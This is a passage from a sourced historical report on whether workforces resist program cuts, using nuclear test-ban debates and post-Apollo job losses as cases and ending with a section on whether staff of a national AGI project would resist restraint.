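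Losing the team mattered less than its size suggests, because its members had never worked together very well. Riordan describes clashes between the physicists and the engineers recruited from the shrinking defense industry, two groups with very different ways of running large projects. Several of the collider's original designers had also returned to their universities and laboratories instead of moving to Texas. By contrast, CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, had kept experienced accelerator builders together from one machine to the next. Physicists later discovered the Higgs boson at its Large Hadron Collider, to which the United States contributed.

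## Did weapons scientists oppose nuclear test bans to protect their work?

Protecting their work was probably one reason, but not the only one. From the 1950s to the early 1990s, most directors of the American weapons laboratories argued against a complete ban on nuclear tests. They seem to have believed their arguments, and they had powerful allies in the armed forces. The directors accepted a ban in the mid-1990s, after Congress had halted testing and while the government was offering billions of dollars for research that did not require it.

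A test ban is milder than closing a weapons program, because the laboratories stay open. But designers used test explosions to check their predictions and train their successors, so a ban threatened a central part of their job.

### From a wartime laboratory to a permanent one

Many of the scientists who built the first atomic bombs were eager to leave. Robert Oppenheimer resigned as director of Los Alamos in October 1945, and within about a year the laboratory had lost more than half its staff, many of them to universities. Harold Agnew, a later director, left in 1946 to finish his doctorate and came back in 1949, according to Barb Mulkin's interview with him, *The View from San Diego*.

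Some scientists who had worked on the bomb campaigned to restrain it. They founded the Federation of Atomic Scientists, soon renamed the Federation of American Scientists, which lobbied for civilian and international control of atomic energy. In June 1946 the United States proposed to the United Nations that an international authority control atomic energy, but the Soviet Union rejected the plan.

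These scientists had excellent job prospects outside weapons work because universities wanted them and the bomb had made physics famous. They could call for limits on nuclear weapons without risking their careers, although Hiroshima and Nagasaki probably influenced them more than career concerns did.

Their departure also changed who worked on weapons. Norris Bradbury, the new director, had to rebuild Los Alamos around people willing to make a career of weapons, and in 1952 a second laboratory opened at Livermore. By the early 1980s the weapons complex employed about 35,000 people, including factory workers. Livermore alone had more than 7,000 staff, according to Hugh DeWitt, a Livermore physicist who argued for a test ban in Physics Today in 1983. Scientists who disliked weapons work had mostly left or never joined, so the staff would probably have been more skeptical of a ban than other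 physicists even if their jobs had been safe.

### "Clean" bombs

By the mid-1950s, radioactive fallout from atmospheric tests had made a ban popular. On 24 June 1957 Edward Teller and Ernest Lawrence, the physicists who had led the campaign for Livermore, met President Eisenhower to argue against one. They told him that the Soviet Union could cheat by testing in secret, and that with more tests the United States could develop bombs without fallout within seven years.

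Two days later Eisenhower told reporters to expect "an absolutely clean bomb" within a few years. His secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, was unconvinced and wrote to urge the president not to change his position on a ban, according to *Notes for Chapter Nineteen*, the online source notes to the book *Brotherhood of the Bomb*. The scientists' influence did not last, since Eisenhower agreed to suspend tests the following year.

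The promise had some basis. The United States tested bombs that produced much less fallout, but it never made one that produced none. There was also little demand for these lower-fallout bombs. In July 1958 the Atomic Energy Commission, which owned the laboratories, was still trying to persuade the Defense Department to order more.

Teller's behavior suggests he cared more about staying ahead of the Soviet Union than about fallout or his own position. When Eisenhower raised the idea of giving the Soviets the technique for making cleaner bombs, which produce less fallout, Teller asked an aide to tell the president it was unwise. Someone whose main aim was to reduce fallout would have welcomed the idea. In 1958 Teller also said he was prepared to resign as director of Livermore if a public statement he planned made it impossible to stay.

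Teller still looked for a compromise that would let the laboratories keep testing. In a July 1958 message, since published by the State Department, he and Willard Libby, one of the atomic energy commissioners, offered two alternatives to a full ban. Each superpower could limit its yearly fallout, or both could stop all fallout beyond their test sites and continue testing underground. The second option was close to what the governments agreed to five years later.

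### The moratorium of 1958–61

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in the autumn of 1958 while they negotiated. According to a 1977 government paper in the State Department's published records, the pause was meant to last a year, and in December 1959 the American government announced that it felt free to resume testing, but it did not do so.

Los Alamos had plenty of other work. According to notes on its monthly reports, testing took up only an estimated 10 to 15 percent of each report. In March 1959 Teller wrote that it was too early to judge the effect on Livermore, whose staff were looking for ways to improve weapons without tests. Direct evidence about morale is scarce, but neither laboratory came close to collapse.

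The pause created one serious technical problem. Designers were not certain that some warheads would stay safe if an accident set off their explosives. In 1960 and 1961, Los Alamos ran about 35 experiments to find out, each with a nuclear yield of less than a pound of TNT.

Bradbury was much less alarmed than Teller. In October 1959 he thought some improved weapons could enter the stockpile without tests, though the Defense Department disagreed. At a meeting of the two laboratories in March 1961, he saw no great urgency to resume testing even if they received permission. Both men had led weapons laboratories, so the job alone cannot explain their different views.

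The Soviet Union broke the moratorium on 1 September 1961 and exploded more than fifty devices in about two months. The United States resumed underground tests within weeks but was not ready to test in the atmosphere again until April 1962. Opponents of a ban took this as confirmation that a pause favors whichever side secretly prepares to end it.

### The price of the 1963 treaty

President Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, both wanted to ban all nuclear tests, according to DeWitt, who relied on the memoir of Glenn Seaborg, Kennedy's chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission. The main obstacle was underground tests, which other countries had trouble telling from earthquakes. Weapons scientists had made the problem look worse by calculating that a large underground cavity could muffle a 300-kiloton explosion so that it looked like one kiloton. (The Hiroshima bomb released about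 15 kilotons.) Washington wanted at least seven on-site inspections a year, and Moscow would allow no more than three.

Early calculations exaggerated how much an underground cavity could muffle an explosion. An American test in a Mississippi salt cavity in 1966 reduced the seismic signal by a factor of about 70, not the calculated 300. By 1983 Livermore's own verification specialist suggested that a 10-kiloton explosion might look like 0.2 kilotons, a factor of 50. Two outside seismologists, Lynn Sykes and Jack Evernden, thought that 15 monitoring stations on Soviet territory would limit hidden tests to two or three kilotons at most. Such tests could still have had some military value, but they were far smaller than the ones that had worried Eisenhower's and Kennedy's advisers.

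The Limited Test Ban Treaty of August 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but allowed them underground. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who lead the American armed forces, supported it on four conditions, which became known as safeguards:

1. an aggressive program of underground tests
2. modern weapons laboratories, with enough interesting research to attract and keep good scientists
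3. readiness to resume tests in the atmosphere
4. better monitoring of other countries' tests.

Kennedy accepted the conditions, and the Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19. The safeguards reassured generals and senators, but they did not win over every weapons scientist. Bradbury supported the treaty, while Teller testified against it. The safeguards also left the laboratories with little to lose, and the United States carried out roughly twice as many tests after the treaty as before it.

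According to the official history of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, the Joint Chiefs did not oppose a "truly effective" complete ban in December 1964. They insisted, however, on keeping inspections until better detection methods had been proven.

### Carter and the laboratory directors

President Carter revived the effort in 1977 and at first made good progress. In November, Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev stopped insisting on an exception for peaceful nuclear explosions, such as those used in civil engineering, and offered to suspend them for three years. William Leonard describes the negotiations in a Columbia University history thesis based on Carter's papers.

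The opposition in Washington proved harder to overcome. The Joint Chiefs had advised against a ban in March 1977, according to their *Summary of JCS Positions and Statements on Nuclear Testing* (1980). A year later Donald Kerr, who ran the Energy Department's weapons programs, testified to Congress against the president's policy. He argued that a ban would weaken confidence in American weapons and do little to stop other countries from building simple ones, which they could do without testing. Leonard attributes Kerr's stand to the department's interest in continued testing. Kerr became director of Los Alamos in 1979, which shows how close the department was to the laboratories but doesn't establish why he opposed the ban.

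According to minutes also published by the State Department, General David Jones told a White House meeting on 2 May 1978 that the Joint Chiefs opposed the ban because verification was weak and because the laboratory directors thought they could not keep enough confidence in the weapons without tests. He admitted that the directors had been considering a permanent ban, not a temporary one. Harold Brown, the secretary of defense and a former director of Livermore, wanted the government to announce that it would resume testing when the treaty expired. He said one advantage was that this would make it easier to keep laboratory staff. Everyone at the meeting agreed that even explosions equal to a few pounds of TNT would help maintain the laboratories.

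According to the State Department's record, Energy Secretary James Schlesinger argued at another meeting in June that if Carter ruled out larger tests, the laboratories' ability to keep their capabilities would depend on whether the ban lasted three years or five.

Officials were therefore openly discussing the laboratories' survival, but not necessarily out of self-interest. If the country needs experienced designers to judge whether old warheads still work, losing them makes the arsenal less reliable. Because the same argument also protects the designers' jobs, an outsider cannot easily tell which concern came first, and the designers may not have known either.

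That summer Schlesinger took Agnew, by then director of Los Alamos, and Roger Batzel, director of Livermore, to see Carter. Agnew told Mulkin in 1981 that they had talked for almost two hours and "turned Carter around", so that he never introduced the treaty. As evidence, Agnew said the meeting had made them many enemies.

Agnew exaggerated, since Carter had weakened the treaty considerably but had not given it up. Carter had already decided in May to propose a treaty of five years instead of a permanent one, partly to meet concerns about reliability. By 11 July he had shortened it to three, as the Joint Chiefs and the Energy Department wanted, but he still refused to allow kiloton-sized tests. Zbigniew Brzezinski, his national security adviser, drafted the new instructions, which said that Carter intended to resume tests after three years unless studies showed this was unnecessary. Carter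 wrote "ok" on the draft.

### What else stopped the treaty

Carter delayed announcing the three-year plan mainly because of another agreement with Moscow, SALT II, which limited long-range missiles and bombers. His political advisers feared that the Senate would not approve both, and Carter noted that SALT was more important and should go first. One adviser warned that a test ban would expose the "divided voices" in his administration, so the laboratories' opposition still mattered indirectly.

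In September 1978 President Carter's negotiators still believed they could settle the remaining issues that month. But they could not settle the number and type of monitoring stations without a decision on how long the treaty would last. The delay doomed the treaty, because the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979 and the Senate never voted even on SALT II. President Reagan formally ended the test-ban negotiations in 1982.

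The laboratories had also helped weaken support abroad for a test ban. Winning over India had been one of Carter's main aims, but when newspapers reported that he might allow kiloton-sized tests, the Indian prime minister, Morarji Desai, warned him that India might not sign a treaty that permitted them.

The National Security Archive, a Washington research group that publishes declassified documents, blames the treaty's failure on the collapse of détente as well as on opposition from the Joint Chiefs and the laboratories. This seems right. The laboratory directors gave the Joint Chiefs their best technical argument, which helped delay the treaty until relations with Moscow were too poor for it to succeed. The directors could not have stopped it alone if the military, the Energy Department and the Senate had all supported it.

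### Were the scientists right about reliability?

In August 1978 three experts with long experience at Los Alamos wrote to Carter to contradict the directors. They were Bradbury, who had retired in 1970; Carson Mark, who had led the laboratory's theoretical division for 26 years; and Richard Garwin, a consultant since 1950. They argued that regular inspection and repair could keep existing weapons reliable without nuclear tests. Inspections had almost never found a problem that required a nuclear test to solve.

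That June, the Federation of American Scientists pointed out that the government had done little testing of finished weapons from the stockpile. Most tests were for developing new designs. Secretary of State Cyrus Vance asked Carter why the laboratories had not been doing reliability tests routinely if they were so important.

Defenders of testing had a stronger argument than these critics acknowledged. In the same issue of Physics Today as DeWitt, an opponent of the ban argued that tests checked the designers' judgment as well as the bombs. The people who assessed old warheads also developed new ones, and when their predictions failed, they were reminded that they could be wrong. Without tests, they might become overconfident or leave.

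DeWitt believed the laboratories had designed efficient but delicate warheads because they never expected a test ban, and then used that delicacy as an argument against one. He thought the laboratories could quickly produce sturdier designs if they had to.

Later evidence mostly favors the three letter writers. *Stockpile reliability and nuclear test bans*, a reply to a 1983 report defending testing, examined problems with three types of warhead and argued that none of these problems had needed a nuclear test to find or fix. Since the last American test, in September 1992, annual reviews have repeatedly found no technical need to resume testing.

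The case for safety tests was stronger. By one estimate prepared for Congress in 1991, the United States would have needed 10 to 20 tests to bring the rest of its arsenal up to modern safety standards. The country reduced the problem by retiring its least safe weapons and changing how it handled others, according to the American Physical Society.

### Self-interest, ideology or honest belief?

The laboratories' arguments changed over time while their conclusion stayed the same.

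| Main argument | Period | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Tests would produce bombs without fallout | 1957–58 | Nobody built one |
| The Soviet Union could hide large underground tests | From 1959 | It could have hidden only small ones |
| Old weapons would become unreliable | From 1978 | They have so far passed their reviews without tests |
| New weapons could destroy Soviet missiles in flight | Early 1980s | The main one, an X-ray laser powered by a bomb, never became a weapon |

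This pattern suggests that many opponents had decided against a ban before they found their reasons. Kincade's *Banning nuclear tests* described the shift from arguments about verification to arguments about reliability as it was happening in 1978. But circumstances had changed too, as better seismology and Soviet concessions had weakened the argument about cheating and the warheads were growing older.

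The split between serving and retired leaders suggests self-interest but doesn't prove it. Agnew and Batzel opposed a ban while they had laboratories to protect, and Bradbury and Mark supported one after they had retired. But Teller still opposed a ban in retirement, and DeWitt argued for one while working at Livermore. Retired scientists may also have been more willing to support a ban because they knew less about the newest designs.

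Laboratory directors care about their budgets and staff even if they earn no profit, so Agnew was too generous when he claimed that people at the national laboratories had "nothing personal to gain" and therefore had good credibility. In 1982 Major General William Hoover of the Energy Department compared the weapons complex to a corporation, told a House subcommittee to think of itself as the board of directors, and asked for more underground tests and about 15 percent more research staff.

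Still, Agnew had gone against his military customers in the early 1960s, when he helped persuade Kennedy to put electronic locks on nuclear weapons, an idea the armed forces resented. He called himself "a lot more of a hawk" than Reagan, and he left the laboratory in 1979 to run a private nuclear company. He probably would have opposed a ban even if his laboratory had been certain to survive it.

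The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson, who studied Livermore in the 1980s, offered another explanation. He compared tests to rites of passage, through which young designers gained standing and learned to trust both their own judgment and nuclear deterrence. On this view, their belief in deterrence was sincere, but their work had helped to create it. His explanation fits the evidence better than deliberate deception does.

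### Stockpile stewardship

The laboratories lost the argument over testing before anyone compensated them. Congress imposed a nine-month moratorium and strict limits on later tests, which President George H. W. Bush signed into law in October 1992. President Clinton extended the moratorium until negotiators finished the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in September 1996, as the National Academies recount in *Stockpile Stewardship Considerations*. The Soviet Union had collapsed and Russia had stopped testing, so the laboratories could no longer argue that a rival was moving ahead.

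The Clinton administration compensated the laboratories as it tried to make the halt in testing permanent. Under the Stockpile Stewardship Program, the laboratories would inspect aging warheads, replace worn parts, and study weapons physics with powerful computers, lasers and experiments that stopped short of a nuclear explosion. Clinton planned to spend about $4.5 billion a year on the program for ten years. Livermore got the National Ignition Facility, a giant laser for fusion experiments. In 1995 the laboratory directors accepted a ban on nuclear explosions of any size, and Clinton promised that the United States would consider leaving the treaty if it could no longer vouch for an essential weapon.

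Critics saw this as buying consent. Like the second safeguard of 1963, the new conditions included modern laboratories able to attract good scientists. The Los Alamos Study Group, which campaigns against nuclear weapons, argued in *No Serious Problems* that the arsenal was already reliable and that better management would cost much less. In *Stockpile Stewardship*, the group added that the Energy Department had asked JASON, a panel of independent scientists, to review its proposed research, but not to assess which parts were necessary or how many scientists the laboratories needed. This omission suggests that the government was not looking only for the cheapest technical solution.

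The program also solved a real problem, because warheads age and somebody has to decide whether a cracked or corroded part matters. A National Academies panel listed a high-quality workforce among the conditions for keeping weapons reliable without tests. Good physicists are unlikely to stay for decades if they only inspect old parts, so some of the ambitious research may have been necessary to keep them.

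Both readings are probably correct. The inspections and repairs were much like what Bradbury, Garwin and Mark had recommended in 1978, but the program went well beyond their proposal. The extra money improved the science and won political support. Nobody can say how much of the extra spending was technically necessary, because the government never tried a smaller program.

Either way, the bargain protected the laboratories. DeWitt had predicted that a ban on explosions above one kiloton would effectively put them out of business, but they survived a ban on all nuclear explosions, with large budgets and new machines. Protecting them made the ban easier to accept, but it also preserved a workforce that could help resume testing and design new weapons.

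The money did not produce lasting agreement. When the Senate considered the treaty in 1999, the directors were cautious about whether stewardship would work. Senators rejected it by 51 votes to 48, for reasons that also included verification and party politics. Twenty years later, two veterans of Los Alamos, John Hopkins and David Sharp, argued that the scientific basis for judging the weapons was eroding. One response in *Nuclear Stockpile Reliability* accepted that tests would increase confidence but raised concerns about the harm to national security.

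The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has never entered into force. It must first be ratified by 44 specific states. Eight of them, including the United States and China, have never ratified it, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. In October 2025 President Trump said he had ordered nuclear weapons tests to begin again. His energy secretary, Chris Wright, soon said the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions.

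## Did the loss of jobs after Apollo produce new space programs?

The job losses after Apollo helped produce one new program, the Space Shuttle, a reusable spacecraft for carrying crews and cargo into orbit. The program was much smaller than the one NASA had asked for. The people who built Apollo could not prevent cuts that eliminated more than 60% of NASA's jobs within five years. But by late 1971, high aerospace unemployment and an approaching presidential election gave President Nixon reasons to approve the Shuttle.

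### A decline that began before the landing

In 1960 NASA had about 10,000 employees and 36,500 contract workers, according to *Gearing Up for Project Apollo*. NASA's *Apollo Expeditions to the Moon* puts the peak at 390,000 people in industry, 33,000 at NASA's centers and 10,000 in universities. *The Space Shuttle Decision* (Heppenheimer 1999) gives a total of 394,000 for 1966.

| Year | People working for NASA, including contractors |
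|---|---|
| 1960 | About 46,500 |
| Mid-1960s peak | 394,000 to 433,000 |
| 1969 | About 243,000 |
| 1971 | 144,000 |
| 1974 | 126,000 |

The usual figure of about 400,000 is therefore reasonable for NASA as a whole but too high for Apollo alone. According to *Moonport*, a history of the Apollo launch site, a NASA official told Congress that Apollo employment had reached 300,000 and then dropped to 153,000 in 18 months.

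By NASA's figures, the workforce had shrunk about 44 percent from its peak by 1969, the year of the first landing. Most of the rockets and spacecraft had been built by then. Van Nimmen, Bruno and Rosholt (1976), in *NASA Historical Data Book, 1958-1968*, attribute the lower spending of 1967 and 1968 to Apollo's shift from development to operations. New development work could have replaced the old, but President Johnson refused to approve any of NASA's proposals for what should follow Apollo. Logsdon (2014), in *Lessons from the Past*, calculates that NASA's share of federal spending outside defense and mandatory programs fell from 19 percent in 1966 to just above 8 percent in 1969.

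About nine in ten of these people worked for contractors, which made the cuts easier. When a company had delivered its last rocket stage, NASA could let the contract end, and the company had to dismiss the staff. The NASA official told Congress that hiring so many government employees for such a short time would have disrupted the civil service. *Moonport* records that the number of people launching Apollo missions at the Kennedy Space Center in Florida fell by half from its 1968 high of 17,000. The center's civil service staff fell only from 2,920 to 2,880 in the 1970 fiscal year.

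Contracting also spread NASA's money across the country, which should have won it support in Congress. But the contracts ended at different times, so the companies probably had little reason to fight the cuts together.

### What happened to the engineers

The Apollo cuts came when the rest of the aerospace industry was shrinking too. As the Vietnam War wound down, military procurement fell from $23.3 billion in 1968 to $18.4 billion in 1971, and a recession in 1970 stopped most orders for airliners. Heppenheimer reports that the industry's employment fell from more than 1.4 million in 1967 to 900,000 in mid-1971. The number of scientists and engineers fell from 235,000 to 145,000 between 1968 and 1972.

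Seattle became the best-known example, with 14 percent unemployment and a billboard asking the last person leaving to turn out the lights. Apollo had little to do with Seattle's job losses, since Boeing assembled its part of the Moon rocket in New Orleans. Boeing's airliner division shrank from 83,700 employees in 1968 to 20,750 in late 1971, mainly because the new 747 had engine trouble and airlines had stopped buying planes.

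At least 85 percent of the division's job losses came before the cancellation of Boeing's supersonic transport, which many people also blamed for them. The division had fallen below 30,000 employees by the end of 1970, and Congress ended federal funding for the airliner, which was meant to compete with the Anglo-French Concorde, in March 1971.

The cancellation did prompt the government to help. On 2 April 1971 Nixon authorized the Technology Mobilization and Reemployment Program. An estimated 75,000 to 100,000 engineers, scientists and technicians were unemployed at the time. The Department of Labor set aside $42 million and expected to place about 40,000 of them in jobs within two years. GAO's *Reemployment Assistance For Engineers, Scientists, And Technicians*, a 1973 audit, found that the program had spent less than a fifth of its money for grants and training.

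| Type of help | Planned recipients | Actual recipients by March 1973 | Budget | Spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel to look for work, up to $500 | 10,000 | 4,594 | $5 million | $0.9 million |
| Moving costs, up to $1,200 | 10,000 | 1,819 | $10 million | $1.1 million |
| Retraining, up to $2,700 paid to an employer | 10,000 | 3,952 | $25 million | $5.6 million |

The department reported that 29,855 of the 50,424 people who registered had found jobs with the program's help. GAO considered this figure too high because local offices had counted people who never registered and others they had not helped. No one compared the participants with similar engineers outside the program, so the program's effect is unknown.

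Local offices mostly looked for jobs in the depressed areas where the engineers lived. In Los Angeles, one office contacted about 180 employers, found 316 openings, made 1,025 referrals and placed 26 people. GAO checked on 20 participants who had retrained as mathematics teachers and found that only two were teaching, although a large school district nearby had 25 vacancies that the local office did not know about.

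Engineers and employers caused some of the difficulty. The typical participant was between 35 and 54, had spent 11 to 20 years in a narrow specialty, and had earned $10,000 to $15,000 a year. Many waited for their old jobs to return. About half of those who registered with one private agency refused to move, and some employers expected engineers to go back to aerospace at the first opportunity.

In early data, professionals who found new jobs took an average pay cut of about $2,500. For someone in the typical salary range, that was a loss of 17 to 25 percent, about the same as the long-run loss among Californians whose employers downsized in the early 1990s.

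In the program's one clear success, researchers first studied which industries could use aerospace skills, and the National Society of Professional Engineers then ran courses for those industries. By January 1973, 302 of the 329 people who enrolled had jobs, mostly in the field they had trained for. The courses may have attracted people who were easier to place, but the result still suggests that retraining works better when organizers first find out who is hiring.

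Few people seem to have feared that these engineers would help a rival country build weapons. GAO called them "a valuable national asset" and worried that their talent would be wasted, not that foreign countries would recruit them. Egypt had hired German rocket engineers only a decade earlier, so the fear would have had some basis. But the Soviet Union already had advanced rockets, and engineers who refused to leave California for a job in another state were unlikely to move abroad.

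### The plans Nixon rejected

In early 1969 Nixon asked a panel called the Space Task Group what should follow Apollo. That August, two weeks after the first landing, NASA presented the group with a plan to send astronauts to Mars in November 1981, and the group recommended preparing for a Mars mission in the 1980s. By then NASA's workforce had shrunk by about 190,000 people from its peak, and the plan would have created work for many of them.

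Nixon rejected it anyway. In January 1970 he told NASA's administrator, Thomas Paine, that polls and his own conversations showed the public wanted space spending cut. In March he announced that the space program would have to compete with other programs for money. NASA suspended production of its Moon rocket and cancelled two of the remaining landings. Logsdon reports that Clay Whitehead, a White House aide, said nobody had ever given the White House a compelling reason to push space.

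Job losses were already large in 1969 and 1970 but did not produce a new program, which suggests that losses alone were not enough. The next presidential election was still far away, and Nixon expected little political benefit from more Moon landings. Congress was also doubtful, and in 1970 the House came within one vote of removing the money for a shuttle and space station.

Two votes in 1971 show how far Congress would go to protect aerospace jobs. In March the House voted 215 to 204 to end the supersonic transport program, despite unemployment in Seattle and the program's support from the country's main labor federation. The aircraft had become very unpopular because of its noise, cost and feared damage to the ozone layer.

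That summer Congress considered guaranteeing $250 million in bank loans for Lockheed, which was close to bankruptcy. Lockheed's chairman warned that up to 60,000 people could lose their jobs. The guarantee passed the House 192 to 189 and the Senate 49 to 48. Senator Lee Metcalf changed his mind during the roll call, saying he would not be the one to put thousands of people out of work. Concern about jobs could decide a close vote, though it was not enough to save a project that most of the public opposed.

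### How the Shuttle won approval

NASA's designers had wanted a Shuttle whose two stages would both fly back and land, at a development cost of $10 billion or more. In May 1971 the Office of Management and Budget, which prepares the president's budget, proposed holding NASA to $3.2 billion a year. The designers responded by putting the fuel in a disposable tank and simplifying the booster, which eventually cut the estimated development cost to about $5.5 billion.

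The budget office's plans for the next year were harsher still and would have ended human spaceflight. Its deputy director, Caspar Weinberger, objected in a memo to Nixon on 12 August 1971. In the memo, which Heppenheimer quotes at length, Weinberger mentioned keeping "hard-to-employ-elsewhere" scientists and engineers at work. But he gave more space to national prestige, and warned that further cuts would strengthen a belief that America's best years were over. Nixon wrote "I agree with Cap" in the margin, which meant protecting NASA's budget but not yet building the Shuttle.

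The White House also tried to find aerospace engineers other work. From July 1971 its staff collected proposals for using their skills in fields such as high-speed rail, two-way television and combined power and waste systems for buildings. William Magruder, who had run the supersonic transport program, led the effort. Many of the ideas faced obstacles from unions, regulators or local governments, and senior officials dropped all the proposals by Christmas. One official said nobody had traded this effort off against the Shuttle, but Heppenheimer argues that its failure freed money that made a larger Shuttle easier to approve.

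NASA's new administrator, James Fletcher, repeatedly argued that the Shuttle would create jobs. In October he told Weinberger that approving it would do so quickly. In November he wrote to Jonathan Rose, a White House aide monitoring aerospace unemployment, that an early start would directly employ 8,800 people by the end of 1972 and 24,000 by the end of 1973.

The budget office's staff recommended cancelling the Shuttle or at least postponing the decision for a year. Weinberger told them that some kind of shuttle would go ahead, but let them look for a cheaper design. In December Nixon accepted a small version. On 3 January 1972 the budget director, George Shultz, sided with NASA and chose the full-sized version. Nixon announced it two days later in California.

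### How much did jobs matter?

Low cost was NASA's main public argument for the Shuttle, but it probably did little to persuade the White House. A panel of outside experts warned in October 1971 that development could cost 30 to 50 percent more than NASA estimated, and an economist at the budget office concluded that the Shuttle could not be justified on cost-effectiveness. According to a review in The Space Review, Logsdon's book *After Apollo?* gives three other reasons for approving the Shuttle: continuing human spaceflight, possible military uses, and jobs for aerospace workers in California, which Nixon considered a key state in the 1972 election.

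John Ehrlichman, Nixon's domestic policy adviser, confirmed the electoral motive in a 1983 interview. He called jobs "a very important consideration in Nixon's mind" because aerospace unemployment was concentrated in states that could decide the election. He was speaking eleven years later, but Fletcher's letter to Rose shows that the White House was following the job numbers at the time. California also had a large stake. *Potential California Income From Manufacturing and Base Operations Space Shuttle*, a paper in Governor Ronald Reagan's files, contains a forecast of about $8.5 billion in development spending and an attempt to estimate the state's share.

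Course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare go too far in stating that only the 1972 election saved something for NASA and that job losses forced Nixon to act. In the autumn of 1971, a senior budget official who was skeptical of human spaceflight agreed that Nixon would not and could not end it. Even without an approaching election, NASA might have received a small glider or more flights of modified Apollo capsules. Nixon also told Fletcher that the country would have to build the Shuttle even if it was a poor investment, because spaceflight was here to stay.

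Military uses also helped, but they do not explain the decision by themselves. NASA had designed the Shuttle's cargo bay to hold large Air Force satellites, but the deputy secretary of defense told Fletcher in October 1971 that some military requirements could be relaxed.

Jobs probably influenced the timing more than any other part of the decision. The budget staff wanted to wait a year, and at the meeting on 3 January Nixon's science adviser still wanted to wait several months. Waiting would have given NASA time to improve its cost estimates, but Nixon would have lost an announcement he could use in the campaign. Even so, he could promise more jobs than he could deliver by election day, since Fletcher expected fewer than 9,000 by the end of that year.

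In Heppenheimer's account, NASA's leaders and White House aides made the argument about jobs, and the laid-off engineers hardly appear. People who have moved to other jobs, or are looking for them, are in a poor position to lobby. Their former managers can still cite their unemployment as a reason for a new program, particularly if the managers' own organization would run it.

### A successor on a fixed budget

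Staff who remained at NASA did not always get the work they wanted. The Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama had developed Apollo's large liquid-fueled rockets, and its director, Eberhard Rees, hoped the Shuttle would use liquid-fueled boosters because they would give his center more work. In March 1972, NASA chose solid-fuel boosters to stay within its budget, since they would cost about $1 billion less to develop than the liquid-fueled type it had favored.

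The Shuttle also let Nixon keep astronauts flying without choosing another destination for them. George Low, Fletcher's deputy, had presented this as an advantage in 1970. Logsdon considers it a lasting weakness, because NASA spent the following decades with large ambitions and too little money to achieve them.

In February 1972, Weinberger told NASA to plan on spending $3.2 billion a year for the foreseeable future. The 24,000 jobs Fletcher had promised equaled about a tenth of the 250,000 that NASA and its contractors had lost between 1966 and 1971. By 1974, with Shuttle development under way, the total workforce had fallen further, to 126,000. Unemployment among Apollo's engineers had helped NASA win a new program, but most of those engineers had to find work elsewhere.

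## Would the staff of a national AGI project resist restraint?

Some staff would probably resist restraint, but they are unlikely to be the main obstacle. Directors, contractors and the sponsoring agency would have as much to lose and better access to decision-makers. No American national AGI project exists yet, so the closest evidence comes from private AI companies. Staff at one of them forced its board to back down in 2023, but in 2026 AI company staff made some of the loudest calls for restraint.

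### What people have proposed

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" in November 2024. It was the top recommendation of 32, according to MeriTalk. The commission wanted Congress to fund multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data center companies. Most of the project's staff would therefore have worked for contractors, as most of Apollo's did.

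Congress has not created a national AGI project. The nearest equivalent is the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025 to speed up scientific research with AI. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) counts 297 projects in the mission's first year. The awards fund many separate pieces of research rather than a single effort to build AGI.

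Genesis may already be gaining supporters and rivals. Its first call for proposals drew responses from all 50 states, according to the Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects* (2026). In *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026), its chief, Darío Gil, disputes reports that his office is diverting research funds to Genesis. Scientists who believe a project is taking their funding can come to oppose it, as many physicists did with the Superconducting Super Collider.

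Other proposals in 2026 were about ownership. In June, Trump said he was open to the government owning part of the AI companies, according to Lichtenberg's *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (2026). The R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argued against any such step, and Ackerman's *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026) argued for going much further. If the government only bought shares, the staff would keep their employers and managers, but the Treasury would lose money whenever restraint lowered the companies' value. Nationalization would make the staff public employees or contractors, and would probably end their own stake in the companies' growth.

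### The argument that a project would entrench itself

Writers on AI governance have worried more about leaders clinging to power than about staff protecting their jobs. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from a nonprofit that wants a worldwide halt to frontier AI, asks how a national project could change course when "those in power may have to give it up". It also expects military rivalry and business interests to push the project forward. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) tentatively opposes merging Western efforts into a single project because that would concentrate power.

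The argument about scientists is older than AI. In his farewell address in January 1961, President Eisenhower warned that public policy could become "the captive of a scientific-technological elite". Herbert York, Livermore's first director, later asked him whom he had in mind, and recalled that Eisenhower named Edward Teller and Wernher von Braun. Applied to AGI, the argument has four steps:

1. The project hires a standing staff.
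2. Their careers and the agency's budget come to depend on its continuing.
3. Political leaders rely on the same people to tell them how dangerous the AI is and how close rivals are.
4. When somebody proposes a pause, the staff resist it, and the leaders know too little to overrule them.

The record of government agencies only partly supports this argument. Herbert Kaufman's *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976) found that 148 of 175 federal agencies that existed in 1923 were still there fifty years later. But the political scientist David Lewis reported in 2002 that 62 percent of the agencies created since 1946 had ended. The difference is partly because Kaufman started with agencies that had already survived their early years. A new AGI project would resemble the agencies Lewis studied more closely, at least in its first decade.

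### How well the steps hold for AGI

A national AGI project is more likely to keep a permanent staff than the comparison with the Manhattan Project suggests. The Manhattan Project and Apollo each had a clear goal, and both cut staff quickly once most of the work was done. An AGI project would have a less obvious end, because its directors could always propose a more capable model or point to a rival that was catching up.

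What people would lose from a long halt, and what they could do about it, depends on their position.

| Group | What a long halt could cost | Main way to resist |
|---|---|---|
| Research staff | Jobs, and work they value | Threatening to leave; public warnings |
| Directors | Their organization and standing | Private advice to political leaders |
| AI, cloud and chip companies | Contracts, and the value of their data centers | Lobbying and lawsuits |
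| Sponsoring agency | Budget and mission | Budget requests; control of information |
| Host regions | Construction work, taxes and some permanent jobs | Members of Congress |

The research staff would have little power as voters. The top AI companies have only about 5,000 technical staff between them, and Apollo's far larger workforce could not prevent deep cuts.

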